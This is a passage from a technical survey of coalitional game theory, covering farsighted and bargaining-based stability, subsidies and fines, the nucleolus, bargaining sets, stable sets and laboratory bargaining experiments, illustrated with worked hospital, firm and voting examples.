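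Ray and Vohra (2013), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, let a leaving group choose only how to divide its own payoff, and coalitions that lose no members keep their payoffs. With this change, every division in the interior of the core forms a farsighted stable set by itself. They call such a set single-payoff because every outcome in it gives the players the same payoffs. No division outside the core can form such a set.

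The division (1.2, 3.9, 1.9) is in the interior because every pair receives more than it could earn on its own. Players 1 and 2 receive 5.1 and could earn 5, players 1 and 3 receive 3.1 and could earn 3, and players 2 and 3 receive 5.8 and could earn 3. Suppose player 1 has left and formed a pair with player 2 that pays them 2 and 3, while player 3 earns 1. Player 2 prefers 3.9 to 3 and leaves the pair, so all three earn 1. They all then prefer the original division, and they sign it.

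The general proof works the same way. Starting from any other outcome, players who receive less than in the target division leave one at a time to be on their own. If a smaller group were still together when these departures stopped, all its members would be getting at least their target payoffs. But the group cannot earn that much, because the target is in the interior of the core. So every player ends up alone, and all of them gain by moving to the target together.

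This only partly answers Wu and colleagues, because the same proof works for every other division in the interior, such as (2.5, 3, 1.5). If all three players expect to end up there, player 1 can profit by walking out of (1.2, 3.9, 1.9). Players 2 and 3 then have 3 to share but expect 4.5 between them, so at least one of them leaves, and all three sign the new division. If they all expect to return to the old division instead, player 1 gains nothing by walking out. Ray and Vohra's theorem gives no reason to prefer one expectation over the other.

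Divisions on the edge of the core can behave differently. In the glove market with one left glove and two right gloves, the only division in the core is (1, 0, 0), where the owner of the left glove gets 1. If the owners of the right gloves form a pair, they earn 0, the same as in the core, so they have no reason to move again. The owner of the left glove cannot get 1 alone, so no series of moves leads back to (1, 0, 0).

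Ray and Vohra find all the farsighted stable sets of this game under a further assumption about what players receive when others leave them behind. Each set gives the owner of the left glove a fixed share between 0 and 1 and contains every way of dividing the rest. If all three players together could earn even slightly more than 1, with the other worths unchanged, these sets would no longer be farsighted stable, and the divisions in the interior of the core would take their place.

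A farsighted stable set can also exist when the core is empty. In the three-person majority game, one such set consists of the three divisions in which two players each get half and the third gets nothing. Ray and Vohra leave open whether every game with transferable payoffs has such a set.

Looking ahead matters less when players cannot make deals across coalitions. In *Coalition Formation*, Ray and Vohra prove that if only groups inside an existing coalition can break away, farsighted players accept exactly the divisions in the core. This extends Ray's 1989 result to longer series of departures. The proof assumes that a group's worth does not depend on what outsiders do.

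### Bargaining under the threat of breakaways

The usual definition lets a departing group share its earnings however it likes. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, assume instead that every coalition, including one that has just broken away, follows the same bargaining rule. The rule is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the members' gains, with the added condition that no breakaway group can offer all its members more.

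A breakaway group's offer to its members depends on how it would divide its own payoff under the same rule, so the calculation starts with single players and works up to larger coalitions. A group that leaves a coalition cannot join outsiders. Separate coalitions do not cooperate, and each chooses its best actions given what the others do. A coalition structure is viable if every coalition in it can find a division that withstands its own members' threats to leave.

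In one example, every pair earns 0.8 and all three players together earn 1, so the core is empty. A pair would split its earnings equally, 0.4 each. The division (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) therefore survives, because every pair includes a player who already has 0.4 and would not gain by leaving.

The three hospitals are in the same position. Any two that broke away would get 2.5 each, so the hospitals can maintain the division (2.5, 2.5, 1). Hospital 3 would like to offer hospital 1 a share of 3 and keep 2, but under this rule the new pair would divide its savings equally, so hospital 1 would still get 2.5. If hospital 3 can sign a contract that gives hospital 1 a share of 3, however, the usual test applies and the division fails.

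Vohra and Ray prove that this kind of solution always exists when payoffs are transferable, members keep the same relative bargaining power in every coalition, and all the players together earn at least as much as any two separate groups. No such guarantee holds when a coalition's earnings depend on what outsiders do. They study three countries that benefit equally from one another's pollution control. If the countries are identical, the payoffs in one version are:

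| Arrangement | Payoff to each country |
|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 3.46 |
| Two cooperate and one stays out | 2.89 for each partner, 3.50 for the outsider |
| All act separately | 2.67 |

When one country leaves, the other two stay together because splitting up would reduce their payoffs to 2.67. Each country can therefore expect 3.50 from leaving. Together, these three payoffs exceed what the three countries can earn as a coalition, so the coalition of three is not viable, although it has the highest total. Here it follows from the model that the remaining pair stays together, whereas under the delta assumption the analyst has to suppose it.

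A cartel of three identical firms has the opposite outcome. In the *Coalition Formation* version, each firm earns 12 in the cartel. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the leaver earns 16 and the others earn 8 each. But the remaining two would each earn more by competing separately, which would leave all three firms with 9, so a firm that foresees this stays in the cartel.

Differences in costs can reverse the result. In one of Vohra and Ray's examples, the firms have unit costs of 1, 3 and 5, and any two of them would stay together after the third had left. By being the only one to leave, the firms could earn 64, 36 and 21.78 respectively, a total of 121.78. The cartel earns 121, so it cannot give each firm as much as that firm could earn by leaving.

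### When later punishment deters a departure

When the same parties deal with one another repeatedly, a group that gains by leaving now may lose more later. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) studies plans that set an arrangement for each period based on what happened earlier. A plan is an equilibrium if no group can make all its members better off by departing from it for one period, counting the effect on later periods. The same must hold during punishments, so the players cannot rely on a punishment that some group would refuse to carry out.

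In their main example, Ann, Bella and Carol decide each month who will share a room for two. They cannot pay one another.

| | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ann's payoff | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bella's payoff | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| Carol's payoff | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

If only the current month matters, no arrangement is stable. For example, if Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both gain by sharing instead. Suppose that after such a switch, Ann and Carol share from the next month on and Bella lives alone. Let δ be the weight each person puts on the future and 1 − δ the weight on the current month. Bella gets 3(1 − δ) + δ from switching and 2 from staying, so she has no reason to switch if δ is at least one half. The punishment is credible under the same condition, because if Ann left Carol to share with Bella, Ann would be the next to live alone.

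A group can leave only if every member agrees, so punishing one member is enough to deter it. Ali and Liu call this member a scapegoat. They prove that deterring groups is no harder than deterring individuals if no two players have exactly the same interests and all are patient enough. Under those conditions, plans that punish a scapegoat can support any achievable payoffs that give each player more than they could secure alone.

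Payments do not help a departing group if everyone can see them. Suppose a firm can earn 10 per period by buying from either of two suppliers. The firm gets all 10 in the core of the one-period game, because it can always cut out one supplier. Ali and Liu describe a plan that gives the firm 4 and each supplier 3 when δ is two thirds. If the firm and one supplier cut out the other, the response depends on how they split the 10:

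- If the firm takes 4 or more, the suppliers get nothing from then on. The supplier who joined in gets at most 6 once, a weighted average of 2, which is less than 3.
- If the firm takes less than 4, the plan continues as before, and the firm has lost money for one period.

Secret payments defeat this plan. Suppose the others see the departure but not how the pair splits the 10, and the suppliers get nothing afterwards. The firm can then give its partner all 10 in the first period and take 10 in every later period. The supplier's weighted average is 3.33 and the firm's is 6.67, so both gain. Ali and Liu prove that under any equilibrium plan, a group that can pay its members secretly must receive at least as much as it could secure by acting as a single player.

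In the hospital example, whether a threat to leave is credible depends heavily on secrecy. Suppose the hospitals rent machines by the year, so the same savings recur, and each hospital initially gets 2 a year. If a pair leaves, at least one of its members gets no more than 2.5 that year. The other two hospitals can then take 3 each in later years and leave that hospital none of the savings. If δ is at least 0.2, this prospect removes its reason to leave.

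The excluded hospital might offer another hospital up to the full 5 that the two would save by leaving together. The threat of becoming the new scapegoat deters the other hospital from accepting if δ is at least 0.4. An offer above 5 would cost the excluded hospital money that year, so continuing to punish it is enough to deter such an offer. If the hospitals in a pair can pay each other secretly, no plan works, however patient the hospitals are, because every pair would have to receive 5 a year and the hospitals do not save enough for that.

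Punishment also fails against players whose interests coincide exactly, because a group cannot hurt one of them without hurting the others. The familiar threat in the prisoner's dilemma, to stop cooperating forever after one betrayal, has a similar weakness, because once the punishment starts, both players gain by agreeing to cooperate for a round. Ali and Liu show that punishing the two players differently can avoid this problem.

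All these plans assume that a departing group can make agreements for only one period at a time. If two hospitals could sign a permanent contract giving each of them 2.5 a year, the third would have no later chance to punish either of them.

Ali and Liu apply the results to wages. If only a firm and its own workers know what it pays, the possible outcomes are exactly those in the core, even when firms and workers deal repeatedly. Public wages allow many more outcomes, because others can punish a firm that poaches workers or a worker who accepts its offer. Workers can use these punishments to hold out for higher pay, and firms can use them to keep pay low. Workers have the most to gain from public wages when workers are plentiful, because competition for jobs would otherwise push their pay down, and firms have the most to gain when workers are scarce.

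## What to do when no division is stable

When no division is stable, the members or an outside authority can change the game by adding money, charging groups that leave, or limiting which groups can form. They can also let the coalition split up or settle for a weaker kind of stability. The three hospitals, for example, can save $6 million together but would need $7.5 million to satisfy every pair. Amounts for the hospitals below are in millions of dollars.

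### Paying the members to stay

*The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest outside subsidy that gives a coalition a stable division. The three hospitals need 7.5 for a stable division and have 6, so their cost of stability is 1.5. The payer pays it only if all three stay together, so the subsidy raises the worth of the full coalition but not that of any pair.

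In the 2018 version of the example by Bachrach and colleagues, the mayor contributes 3 towards the larger machine and each hospital pays 2. A pair of hospitals then pays 4, less than the 5 it would pay for a standard machine. A contribution of 1.5 would be enough, because each hospital would pay 2.5 and a pair would save nothing by leaving.

Even the smaller subsidy, 1.5, exceeds the waste it prevents, since total spending on machines rises only from 9 to 10 if a pair leaves. The subsidy can still be sensible, because the hospitals receive the money and can spend it on something else. A city that cares only about its own budget would refuse to pay it. The hospitals also have a reason to exaggerate what they could gain by leaving, since a higher figure can mean a larger subsidy.

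The subsidy can be large even when the full coalition is the most productive arrangement. Bachrach and colleagues prove that in a superadditive game with n players and no negative worths, the total needed to keep every group from leaving is at most √n times what the full coalition earns. Some games come close to this limit. Suppose seven players form seven overlapping trios, with each player in three trios and any two trios sharing exactly one member. A group that contains a whole trio can claim a prize of 1, and other groups get nothing. Each trio must therefore receive at least 1. Adding up the seven trios' payments counts each player three times, so the players need 7/3 in total. The full coalition earns only 1, so the subsidy is about 1.33, which is more than the prize.

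If a superadditive game has n identical players, the limit is much lower, at 2 − 2/(n + 1) times the coalition's worth. For three players the limit is 1.5 times, which the majority game reaches. The hospitals need 7.5/6 = 1.25 times their worth.

Finding the smallest subsidy can be hard. In voting games where players have different numbers of votes, deciding whether a given subsidy is enough is coNP-complete. A simple rule is to pay each voter their votes divided by the number needed to win, so that every winning group gets at least 1. Bachrach and colleagues show that this rule never pays more than twice the minimum total if no single voter can win alone. With 4, 3 and 2 votes and 5 needed to win, the rule pays 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, a total of 1.8. Any two of these voters can win, so paying each 0.5, a total of 1.5, would be enough.

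A subsidy keeps full protection against blocking because every group receives at least its worth, but that protection ends if the payments stop.

### Charging groups that leave

A penalty reduces what groups can gain by leaving instead of raising what they get by staying. Under the equal division (2, 2, 2), each pair receives 4 but could save 5 by leaving, so a fine of 1 on any group that leaves removes the gain. No smaller fine works under any division, because with a fine of ε, each pair must receive at least 5 − ε. Each player is in two pairs, so adding the three pairs' requirements gives 2 × 6 ≥ 15 − 3ε, and ε must be at least 1.

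The ε-core is the set of divisions that pay out exactly v(S) and satisfy

x(T) ≥ v(T) − ε for every smaller group T inside S.

The least core is the ε-core for the smallest nonnegative ε that allows at least one division. For the hospitals, that ε is 1 and the least core contains only (2, 2, 2).

This version is the strong ε-core, in which every group that leaves pays the same amount. In the weak ε-core, a group pays ε for each member who leaves, so T must receive at least v(T) − ε|T|, where |T| is the number of members in T. A pair then pays 2ε, and a charge of 0.5 per hospital is enough.

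| Measure | Worth of one hospital | Worth of two | Worth of all three | Stable division |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 6 | None |
| Subsidy of 1.5 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | (2.5, 2.5, 2.5) |
| Fine of 1 per group | −1 | 4 | 6 | (2, 2, 2) |
| Fine of 0.5 per member | −0.5 | 4 | 6 | (2, 2, 2) |

The smallest subsidy always equals the number of players times the smallest fine per member, here 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Bachrach and colleagues credit this result to Bejan and Gómez, who raise the subsidy by taxing the players instead of using outside money. For example, the city could tax each hospital 0.5, whether it stays or leaves, and return the 1.5 if all three stay. A pair that left would keep 5 − 1 = 4, the same as if each had paid the fine.

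The same result relates the subsidy to a flat fine on any group that leaves. Such a group has at most n − 1 members, so a flat fine of n − 1 times the per-member fine deters every group that the per-member fine deters. The smallest subsidy is therefore at least n/(n − 1) times the smallest flat fine. For the hospitals, the subsidy is exactly 1.5 times the flat fine.

A fine costs nothing if nobody leaves, but someone must be able to collect it from a group that has left. It also removes the members' protection against bad divisions. Each pair of hospitals still receives 1 less than it could save on its own, and a heavier fine would make worse divisions stable. With a fine of 5, even (6, 0, 0) is stable, because hospitals 2 and 3 would keep nothing if they left together.

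### The nucleolus

The least core can contain many divisions, and the nucleolus selects one. David Schmeidler introduced it in 1969. For any division x, the excess of a group T is v(T) − x(T), which is positive if the group could earn more on its own than it receives. Among the divisions that give each member at least what they could earn alone, the nucleolus minimizes the largest excess. If several divisions tie, it minimizes the second-largest excess among them, and so on.

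Suppose hospital 3 has two owners, A and B, and can join an agreement only if both consent. The least core gives 2 to each of the other hospitals and 2 to the owners, who can split their 2 in any way without changing the largest excess, which is 1. The split changes the excess of the group made up of hospitals 1 and 2 and owner A. The two hospitals can save 5 without help, so this group is worth 5. It receives 4 plus A's share, so its excess is 1 minus A's share. The same group with B in place of A has an excess of 1 minus B's share. The larger of these two excesses is smallest when the owners get 1 each, so the nucleolus is (2, 2, 1, 1).

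The nucleolus is stable whenever a stable division exists. Otherwise, it is a division that makes the largest gain any group could get by leaving as small as possible, but that group can still leave. Any two hospitals can gain 1 by abandoning (2, 2, 2), so the division lasts only if leaving costs them at least that much.

The choice of division also affects the subsidy if the city can add to the hospitals' shares but not reduce them. The subsidy is 1.5 if the city starts from (2, 2, 2) and adds 0.5 to each share, or starts from (2.5, 2.5, 1) and adds 1.5 to the last share. But if the hospitals have agreed on (6, 0, 0), hospitals 2 and 3 need 5 between them, so the subsidy is 5.

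### Limiting which groups can form

Meir, Rosenschein and Malizia compare several remedies in *Subsidies, Stability, and Restricted Cooperation in Coalitional Games*, using the example of three companies that plan an advertising campaign. Together the companies earn 12. Companies A and B earn 10 as a pair, and each company earns 4 alone. To stay, A and B need 10 between them and C needs 4, so no division of 12 is stable. A subsidy of 2 would make (5, 5, 4) stable. If A and B cannot work together without C, (4, 4, 4) is stable without a subsidy.

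Forbidding one pair is enough for the hospitals too. If hospitals 1 and 3 can share a machine only when hospital 2 takes part, (1, 4, 1) is stable, as in the example of hospitals along a road. Hospitals 1 and 3 then receive only 2 between them, although they could have saved 5 as a pair. Forbidding all three pairs would make every division without a negative share stable, including (6, 0, 0). But if talks failed, the hospitals would have to buy three standard machines for 15, instead of spending 10 as a pair and a single hospital.

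Limiting which groups can break away can reduce or eliminate the subsidy needed for stability. Suppose any three of five voters can take a prize of 1. With no limits, each voter needs one third, for a total of 5/3. If voter 5 cannot join a breakaway group, only the trios among the other four matter, and a total of 4/3 is enough. If the voters stand in a line and only neighbours can combine, every winning group includes the middle voter, so giving that voter the whole prize is stable without a subsidy.

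For superadditive games, Meir and colleagues prove general bounds on how much a coalition must pay its members to keep them from leaving. If only pairs and single players can leave, the coalition never needs more than 1.5 times its worth. If the players form a network with a single cycle and only connected groups can leave, it never needs more than twice its worth. Without superadditivity, restricting which groups can leave may not help at all. For example, if each player alone can claim the whole prize, forbidding larger groups from leaving changes nothing.

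### Letting the coalition split up

A cheaper option than any of these is for advertising companies A and B to work together while C works alone. The three then earn 14 in total instead of 12, and the payoffs (5, 5, 4) are stable without a subsidy, provided the other pairs gain nothing by working together. Paying 2 to keep all three in one campaign would make sense only if the payer benefited from the joint campaign in some other way.

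Aumann and Dreze worked out when such a split is stable against every group, including groups that mix members of different coalitions. As Airiau and Sen, in *On the stability of an Optimal Coalition Structure*, explain, the test replaces the worth of each group with the most it could earn by dividing itself into separate groups. A coalition structure has a stable list of payoffs exactly when two conditions hold:

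- the structure has the highest total worth of any structure
- the game with the revised worths has a non-empty core

The revised worth of all three companies is 14, and (5, 5, 4) is in the core. Splitting up therefore helps when the full coalition earns less than its parts could earn separately. The members lose nothing by separating, and every group keeps its full protection against blocking.

This does not help the hospitals. Their game is superadditive, so the revised worths equal the original ones and the core is still empty. Accepting a split into a pair and a single hospital means ignoring offers from the hospital left outside.

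Airiau and Sen study cases in which even the best structure is unstable, and propose payments between coalitions. In their five-player example, the best structure leaves player 1 alone with 4, while players 2 and 3 share 8 and players 4 and 5 share 10. Player 1 and any one of the others could earn 10.5 together. If each pair splits its earnings equally, players 1 and 2 receive a total of 8, so they could gain 2.5 by forming their own pair.

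If each of the other four players pays 0.5 to player 1, the payoffs become (6, 3.5, 3.5, 4.5, 4.5). The most any group can gain by leaving falls to 1, so some group still has a reason to leave. The two pairs that pay now receive less than they could earn by keeping their money.

### Requiring more support for a break-up

Yang changes the rules for leaving instead of the payoffs. Under his strong version, described earlier, one dissatisfied group is enough to break up a coalition. His two weaker versions require more:

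- Under medium stability, a coalition breaks up only if the groups that result would earn more in total.
- Under weak stability, it breaks up only if every resulting group would earn more than its members receive now.

All three versions also require that no set of whole coalitions could earn more by merging.

The hospitals save 6 together and at most 5 in separate groups, so under both weaker versions every individually rational division of the 6 is stable, including (6, 0, 0). Under that division, hospitals 2 and 3 could save 5 by leaving, but hospital 1 would lose its 6 and can therefore prevent the break-up.

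Another of Yang's examples shows how the two versions differ. Alice, Bob and their daughter Carol receive 0, 6 and 2 as a family. If they separated, Alice and Carol could have 6 together, and Bob could have 4 alone. Under weak stability the family stays together because Bob would lose 2. But separation would raise the total from 8 to 10, so Alice and Carol could pay Bob 3 to agree. They would then have 3 between them instead of 2, and Bob would have 7 instead of 6. Medium stability accounts for such payments, so it is the more natural choice when members can pay each other.

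Every game has a stable outcome under both weaker versions, since the structure with the highest total worth always qualifies. Yang also shows how to reach a medium-stable structure from any starting point, by repeatedly choosing the split or merger that raises the total most. The method builds on *Stable partitions in coalitional games*, in which Apt and Radzik judge structures by total worth alone and do not say how members share it.

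The process can stop before it reaches the highest total. In one of Apt and Radzik's examples, players 1 and 2 can earn 1 together, players 1 and 3 can earn 2, and all other groups earn nothing. Once players 1 and 2 have formed a pair, no split or merger raises the total. To raise it, player 1 would have to leave player 2 and join player 3 in a single step.

*The Weak Core, Partition-based Universal Stability, and their Risk Associations* (Yang, 2024) gives a result like Ray's on credible threats. The weak core stays the same if the only groups counted as threats are those that could themselves stay together under the same weak standard.

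These definitions suit a partnership that its members can dissolve only by mutual consent. They do not suit the hospitals if any two can sign a contract and leave, because the hospital they leave behind cannot stop them. The only individual guarantee left is that each hospital gets at least what it could save alone.

### Discounting objections that others can counter

The bargaining set keeps some protection for dissatisfied members, but only their objections that cannot be countered rule out a division. *The Bargaining Set and Coalition Formation* (Shimomura, 2021) traces it to Aumann and Maschler's work in 1964. Suppose players i and j belong to the same coalition. Player i objects to j by proposing a group that includes i but not j, in which i gets more than now and no member gets less. Player j can counter with a group that includes j but not i. This group must give all its members at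 least what they have now, and must match the objection's offer to any member who received one. A division is in the bargaining set if every objection has a counter.

Under (2, 2, 2), hospital 1 might object to hospital 3 by offering hospital 2 a share of 2.4 and keeping 2.6. Hospital 3 can match that offer and also keep 2.6, which is more than its current 2. The same reply works for every objection, because an objector that keeps more than 2 must offer its partner less than 3.

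Under (2.5, 2.5, 1), however, hospital 3 can object to hospital 1 by proposing to pair with hospital 2, giving it 3 and keeping 2 for itself. Hospital 1 cannot match that offer and keep its own 2.5, because a pair has only 5 to divide. For the three hospitals together, the equal division is the only one under which every objection can be matched.

In 1963, Davis and Maschler and, separately, Bezalel Peleg proved that the bargaining set is never empty for any coalition structure that can give each player at least what they could earn alone. A division can always be found because, as Airiau and Sen note, the nucleolus always belongs to the bargaining set. But since the theorem covers every such structure, the players cannot use the bargaining set to choose among them. If hospitals 1 and 2 form a pair, the bargaining set gives (2.5, 2.5, 0), and hospital 3 cannot object because it belongs to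 a different coalition.

Later definitions allow whole groups to object, including groups that cut across the existing coalitions. Shimomura points out that in the best-known of these, by Andreu Mas-Colell, the group that counters may share no members with the group that objected, in which case its offer does nothing to stop the original departure. Lin Zhou therefore required the two groups to overlap and each to include someone the other lacks. With transferable payoffs, Zhou's bargaining set is non-empty for at least one coalition structure.

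The hospitals lose protection against a departure that happens before anyone can reply. Two hospitals that abandon (2, 2, 2) gain 0.5 each if they can sign a binding contract immediately. Fear of a counteroffer keeps them in the coalition only if the third hospital has time to make one.

### Stable sets

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable sets, defined earlier, accept a collection of divisions that do not dominate one another but together dominate all other individually rational ones. In the three-person majority game, one stable set has three members:

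(½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½).

None of these three divisions dominates another, because moving from one to another benefits only one player, who cannot make the change alone. In any other division, at least two players receive less than one half. Those two can take the prize and split it equally, which produces one of the three divisions.

The hospitals need a larger set because all three can save more than a pair. One stable set contains every division in which two hospitals receive the same amount, between 2.5 and 3, and the third receives the rest, such as (2.5, 2.5, 1) and (3, 3, 0). If two hospitals receive less than 2.5 each, they can move to a division in the set that gives them both 2.5. In every other division outside the set, two hospitals receive at least 2.5 each but unequal amounts. In (3, 2.6, 0.4), for example, hospitals 2 and 3 both prefer (2.7, 2.7, 0.6), which gives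 them 3.3 in total, less than the 5 they could save as a pair.

In *What is a VNM stable set, really?*, Nisan (2021) interprets a stable set as the outcomes that players consider plausible. Players reject an outcome only if some group could move to a better one that is also plausible, since they do not expect an implausible outcome to last.

A division in a stable set can still be blocked. In the majority game, players 1 and 3 can block (½, ½, 0), as in the earlier series of offers. The division survives only if player 1 stays with player 2, foreseeing that after a deal with player 3, players 2 and 3 could move to (0, ½, ½). The stable set also doesn't determine which two players will share the prize.

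### Games without a stable set

For more than 20 years, no one knew whether every game has a stable set. Lucas (1968) settled the question in *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution*, with a detailed proof that the ten-player game mentioned earlier has no stable set, although it has a core.

Nisan explains the failure through three regions of divisions. In each region, one of players 1, 3 and 5 receives less than 1 and the other two receive exactly 1. Player 1 can pass the smaller share to player 3 with the help of players 7 and 9. In the same way, player 3 can pass it to player 5, and player 5 can pass it back to player 1. Players 7 and 9 both gain from each move, but their combined payoff always stays below 1, so another move is always possible. Only moves of this kind dominate divisions in the three regions.

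Suppose a stable set exists. It must contain a division from one of the regions, since otherwise nothing in the set would dominate the divisions there. Say it contains x, in which player 1 has the smaller share. The contradiction then follows in four steps:

1. Every division that passes the smaller share to player 3 and pays players 7 and 9 more than x does dominates x, so it must be outside the set.
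2. Something in the set must dominate each of these excluded divisions. It can only be a division z that gives the smaller share to player 5 and pays players 7 and 9 still more.
3. Divisions that pass the smaller share from z back to player 1 and pay players 7 and 9 more than z does must also be outside the set. Something in the set must dominate them, and it can only be a division w that gives the smaller share to player 3.
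4. But w pays players 7 and 9 more than x does, so step 1 says that it is outside the set.

The majority game has a stable set even though its offers cycle. Here, by contrast, the payoffs to players 7 and 9 rise at every step, so the offers never return to an earlier division. *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores* shows that some games with 14 or more players have no stable set and an empty core.

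Nisan, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes a generalisation in which players can disagree about which outcomes are plausible. Each player also has beliefs about what the others would think if a given outcome were proposed. A player rules out an outcome if they believe that some group could improve on it and that all its members would consider the improvement plausible. In Lucas's game, player 1 might keep the smaller share because they expect player 3 to pass it on to player 5, so a move to player 3 would not last. Player 1 might also believe that player 3 expects player 5 to keep it.

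Nisan sketches a proof that beliefs of this kind always exist in zero-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to turn other games into zero-sum games by adding a fictitious player.

The theory guarantees that a solution exists, but it rules out very little. Nisan points out that in some games a player could treat any single division as the only plausible outcome. Players' beliefs also need not be accurate, so a group that could gain by leaving may stay only because its members are wrong about what the others would do.

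## Evidence from experiments and from real cost sharing

Strong stability suggests that players will form the coalition of all players when it has a stable division, and that they will then choose one of its stable divisions. Either prediction can fail without the other. Players may leave someone out even though a stable division exists, or they may all agree on shares that some group could improve on by leaving. Laboratory experiments can tell the two failures apart because the experimenter sets the worth of every group.

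### One player whom the others need

Murnighan and Roth (1977), in *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study*, tested an extreme case with a monopolist and two weaker players. The monopolist could earn the full prize with either of the others, and all three together could earn no more. Nobody could earn anything without the monopolist. If the prize is 100, the only stable division is (100, 0, 0), with everything going to the monopolist, as in the glove market with one left glove.

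The players' agreements were far from this. Across the experiment's six conditions, average payoffs were close to the Shapley value, which gives the monopolist about 67 and each of the others about 17. The conditions differed in what the players knew and whether they could exchange messages. Monopolists earned less when players could send messages and when everyone learned how the money had been divided. Without messages, monopolists' payoffs rose as the experiment went on.

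Experiments with larger groups supported the core more strongly. In *Large Group Bargaining in a Characteristic Function Game*, seven to twelve people played a game with one monopolist. The monopolist's payoffs rose over seven trials and approached the core in most conditions, probably because ten weaker players find it harder to hold out together than two do. Yan, Friedman and Munro (2016), in *An experiment on a core controversy*, studied markets where one side has one extra trader, so the core gives all the gains to the other side. Traders on the larger side could have resisted by colluding, but they seldom succeeded, and they did so less often over time.

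Free conversation has the opposite effect. In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, Lu and Stancsics (2024) gave groups of three students five minutes to bargain in a public chat. The three could earn 100 together. The strong player could earn Y with one of the others, where Y was 10, 30 or 90 depending on the version, and no other group could earn anything. Each version had 36 students.

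When Y is 10 or 30, equal shares are stable because the strong player and one partner together receive about 67, which is more than Y. When Y is 90, each weaker player adds only 10 to what the other two can earn, so a stable division must give the strong player at least 80. The strong player's average payoff was about 34, 35 and 41 in the three versions. Equal division was the most common result in every version, and no strong player received as much as 80 when Y was 90.

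Another 36 students played a version in which two players could earn the whole 100 without the third. The third player's only stable share is 0, but players in that role received 20 on average.

### Strong and weak pairs

*The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games* (Nash, 2008) proposed a way for players to form coalitions by voting. A player can accept another as an agent, and the final agent divides the money. *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games* (Nagel, Nash and colleagues, 2012) tried the method with people in ten three-player games. All three players together could earn 120, a player alone earned nothing, and the amount a pair could earn varied.

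Shinoda and Funaki (2025) report in *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining* that nearly all groups in the 2012 experiment formed the coalition of all three, and that more than half of these groups divided the money equally. But the equal division, (40, 40, 40), is stable in only one of the ten games. In five games no division is stable, and in the other four, players A and B could earn at least 90 as a pair instead of the 80 they receive. The method was therefore good at producing full cooperation, but the shares were often outside the core.

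The players in that experiment had no chat window, but they stayed in the same groups and roles throughout, so an agent who took everything in one round risked punishment in the next. The final agent could also impose a division, so two players could not reject it and sign a separate deal.

Shinoda and Funaki repeated the ten games with freer bargaining. Their 360 students could propose any coalition that included themselves, along with a division of its worth, at any time during a five-minute round. Everyone in the group saw every offer, and a deal took effect once every member of the proposed coalition had accepted it. Half the students also had a public chat window, though they wrote few messages. In the table, the total needed is the smallest amount that would satisfy every pair. A stable division exists when that total is at most 120.

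| Game | Worth of AB | Worth of AC | Worth of BC | Total needed | All three agreed (of 120 groups) | Division in the core |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 90 | 155 | 19 | – |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | 70 | 145 | 12 | – |
| 3 | 120 | 100 | 50 | 135 | 11 | – |
| 4 | 120 | 100 | 30 | 125 | 14 | – |
| 5 | 100 | 90 | 70 | 130 | 26 | – |
| 6 | 100 | 90 | 50 | 120 | 31 | 1 |
| 7 | 100 | 90 | 30 | 110 | 31 | 6 |
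| 8 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 105 | 63 | 37 |
| 9 | 90 | 70 | 30 | 95 | 51 | 32 |
| 10 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 109 | 109 |

All three players agreed in 82 of the 600 groups with an empty core (14%) and in 285 of the 600 with a non-empty one (48%). This difference supports the first prediction but overstates how much the existence of a stable division matters. In games 1 to 4, players A and B can earn the full 120 without C, so they have no financial reason to include C. Games 5 and 6 give a fairer comparison. The core is empty in game 5 and contains only (70, 30, 20) in game 6, yet three-way agreements rose only from 26 to 31. Agreement became common when the players had much more to divide than the minimum needed for a stable division.

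Of the 600 groups that could have chosen a stable division, 185 did. Another 315 failed to form the coalition of all three, and 100 formed it but chose shares outside the core. Of the 185 stable divisions, 109 were in game 10, the only game in which equal shares are stable. In games 6 to 9, only 76 of 480 groups (16%) chose a stable division.

The chat window made three-way agreement more likely, especially when the same three people stayed together. Without the chat window, keeping groups together had no clear effect, so repeated play alone is unlikely to explain the high rate of cooperation in the 2012 experiment. Shinoda and Funaki attribute the difference mainly to the bargaining rules.

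### How unequal the stable divisions are

Other things matter besides the size of the core. In *An Experimental Implementation of the Core*, Leng had 630 students bargain in groups of three by submitting offers over 30 rounds. All three could earn 150 together, and nobody could earn anything alone. The table gives the stable division closest to equal shares in each game.

| Worths of AB, AC, BC | Total needed | Most equal stable division | All three agreed |
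|---|---:|---|---:|
| 140, 100, 90 | 165 | None | 14% |
| 140, 120, 70 | 165 | None | 7% |
| 130, 90, 80 | 150 | (70, 60, 20) | 43% |
| 130, 110, 60 | 150 | (90, 40, 20) | 25% |
| 130, 80, 60 | 135 | (65, 65, 20) | 76% |
| 130, 100, 40 | 135 | (80, 50, 20) | 41% |
| 90, 50, 40 | 90 | (50, 50, 50) | 90% |
| 90, 70, 20 | 90 | (50, 50, 50) | 90% |

Two games in the table each need a total of 135, which leaves 15 to spare. Players agreed in 76% of rounds when they could give A and B equal shares, but in only 41% when a stable division had to give A at least 80. The two games that need exactly 150 differ in the same way. Existence theorems give the same result for both games in each pair, but the players found the more equal divisions easier to accept.

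When all three did agree, their shares were fairly close to the core and moved closer with experience. In the game whose only stable division is (90, 40, 20), the average division was about (77, 43, 29) over all 30 rounds and (85, 39, 26) over the last 15.

*Decentralized Matching with Transfers* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in assignment games, where a stable division always exists. The players' matches and total earnings depended on whether equal shares were in the core, although the standard theory predicts no such effect.

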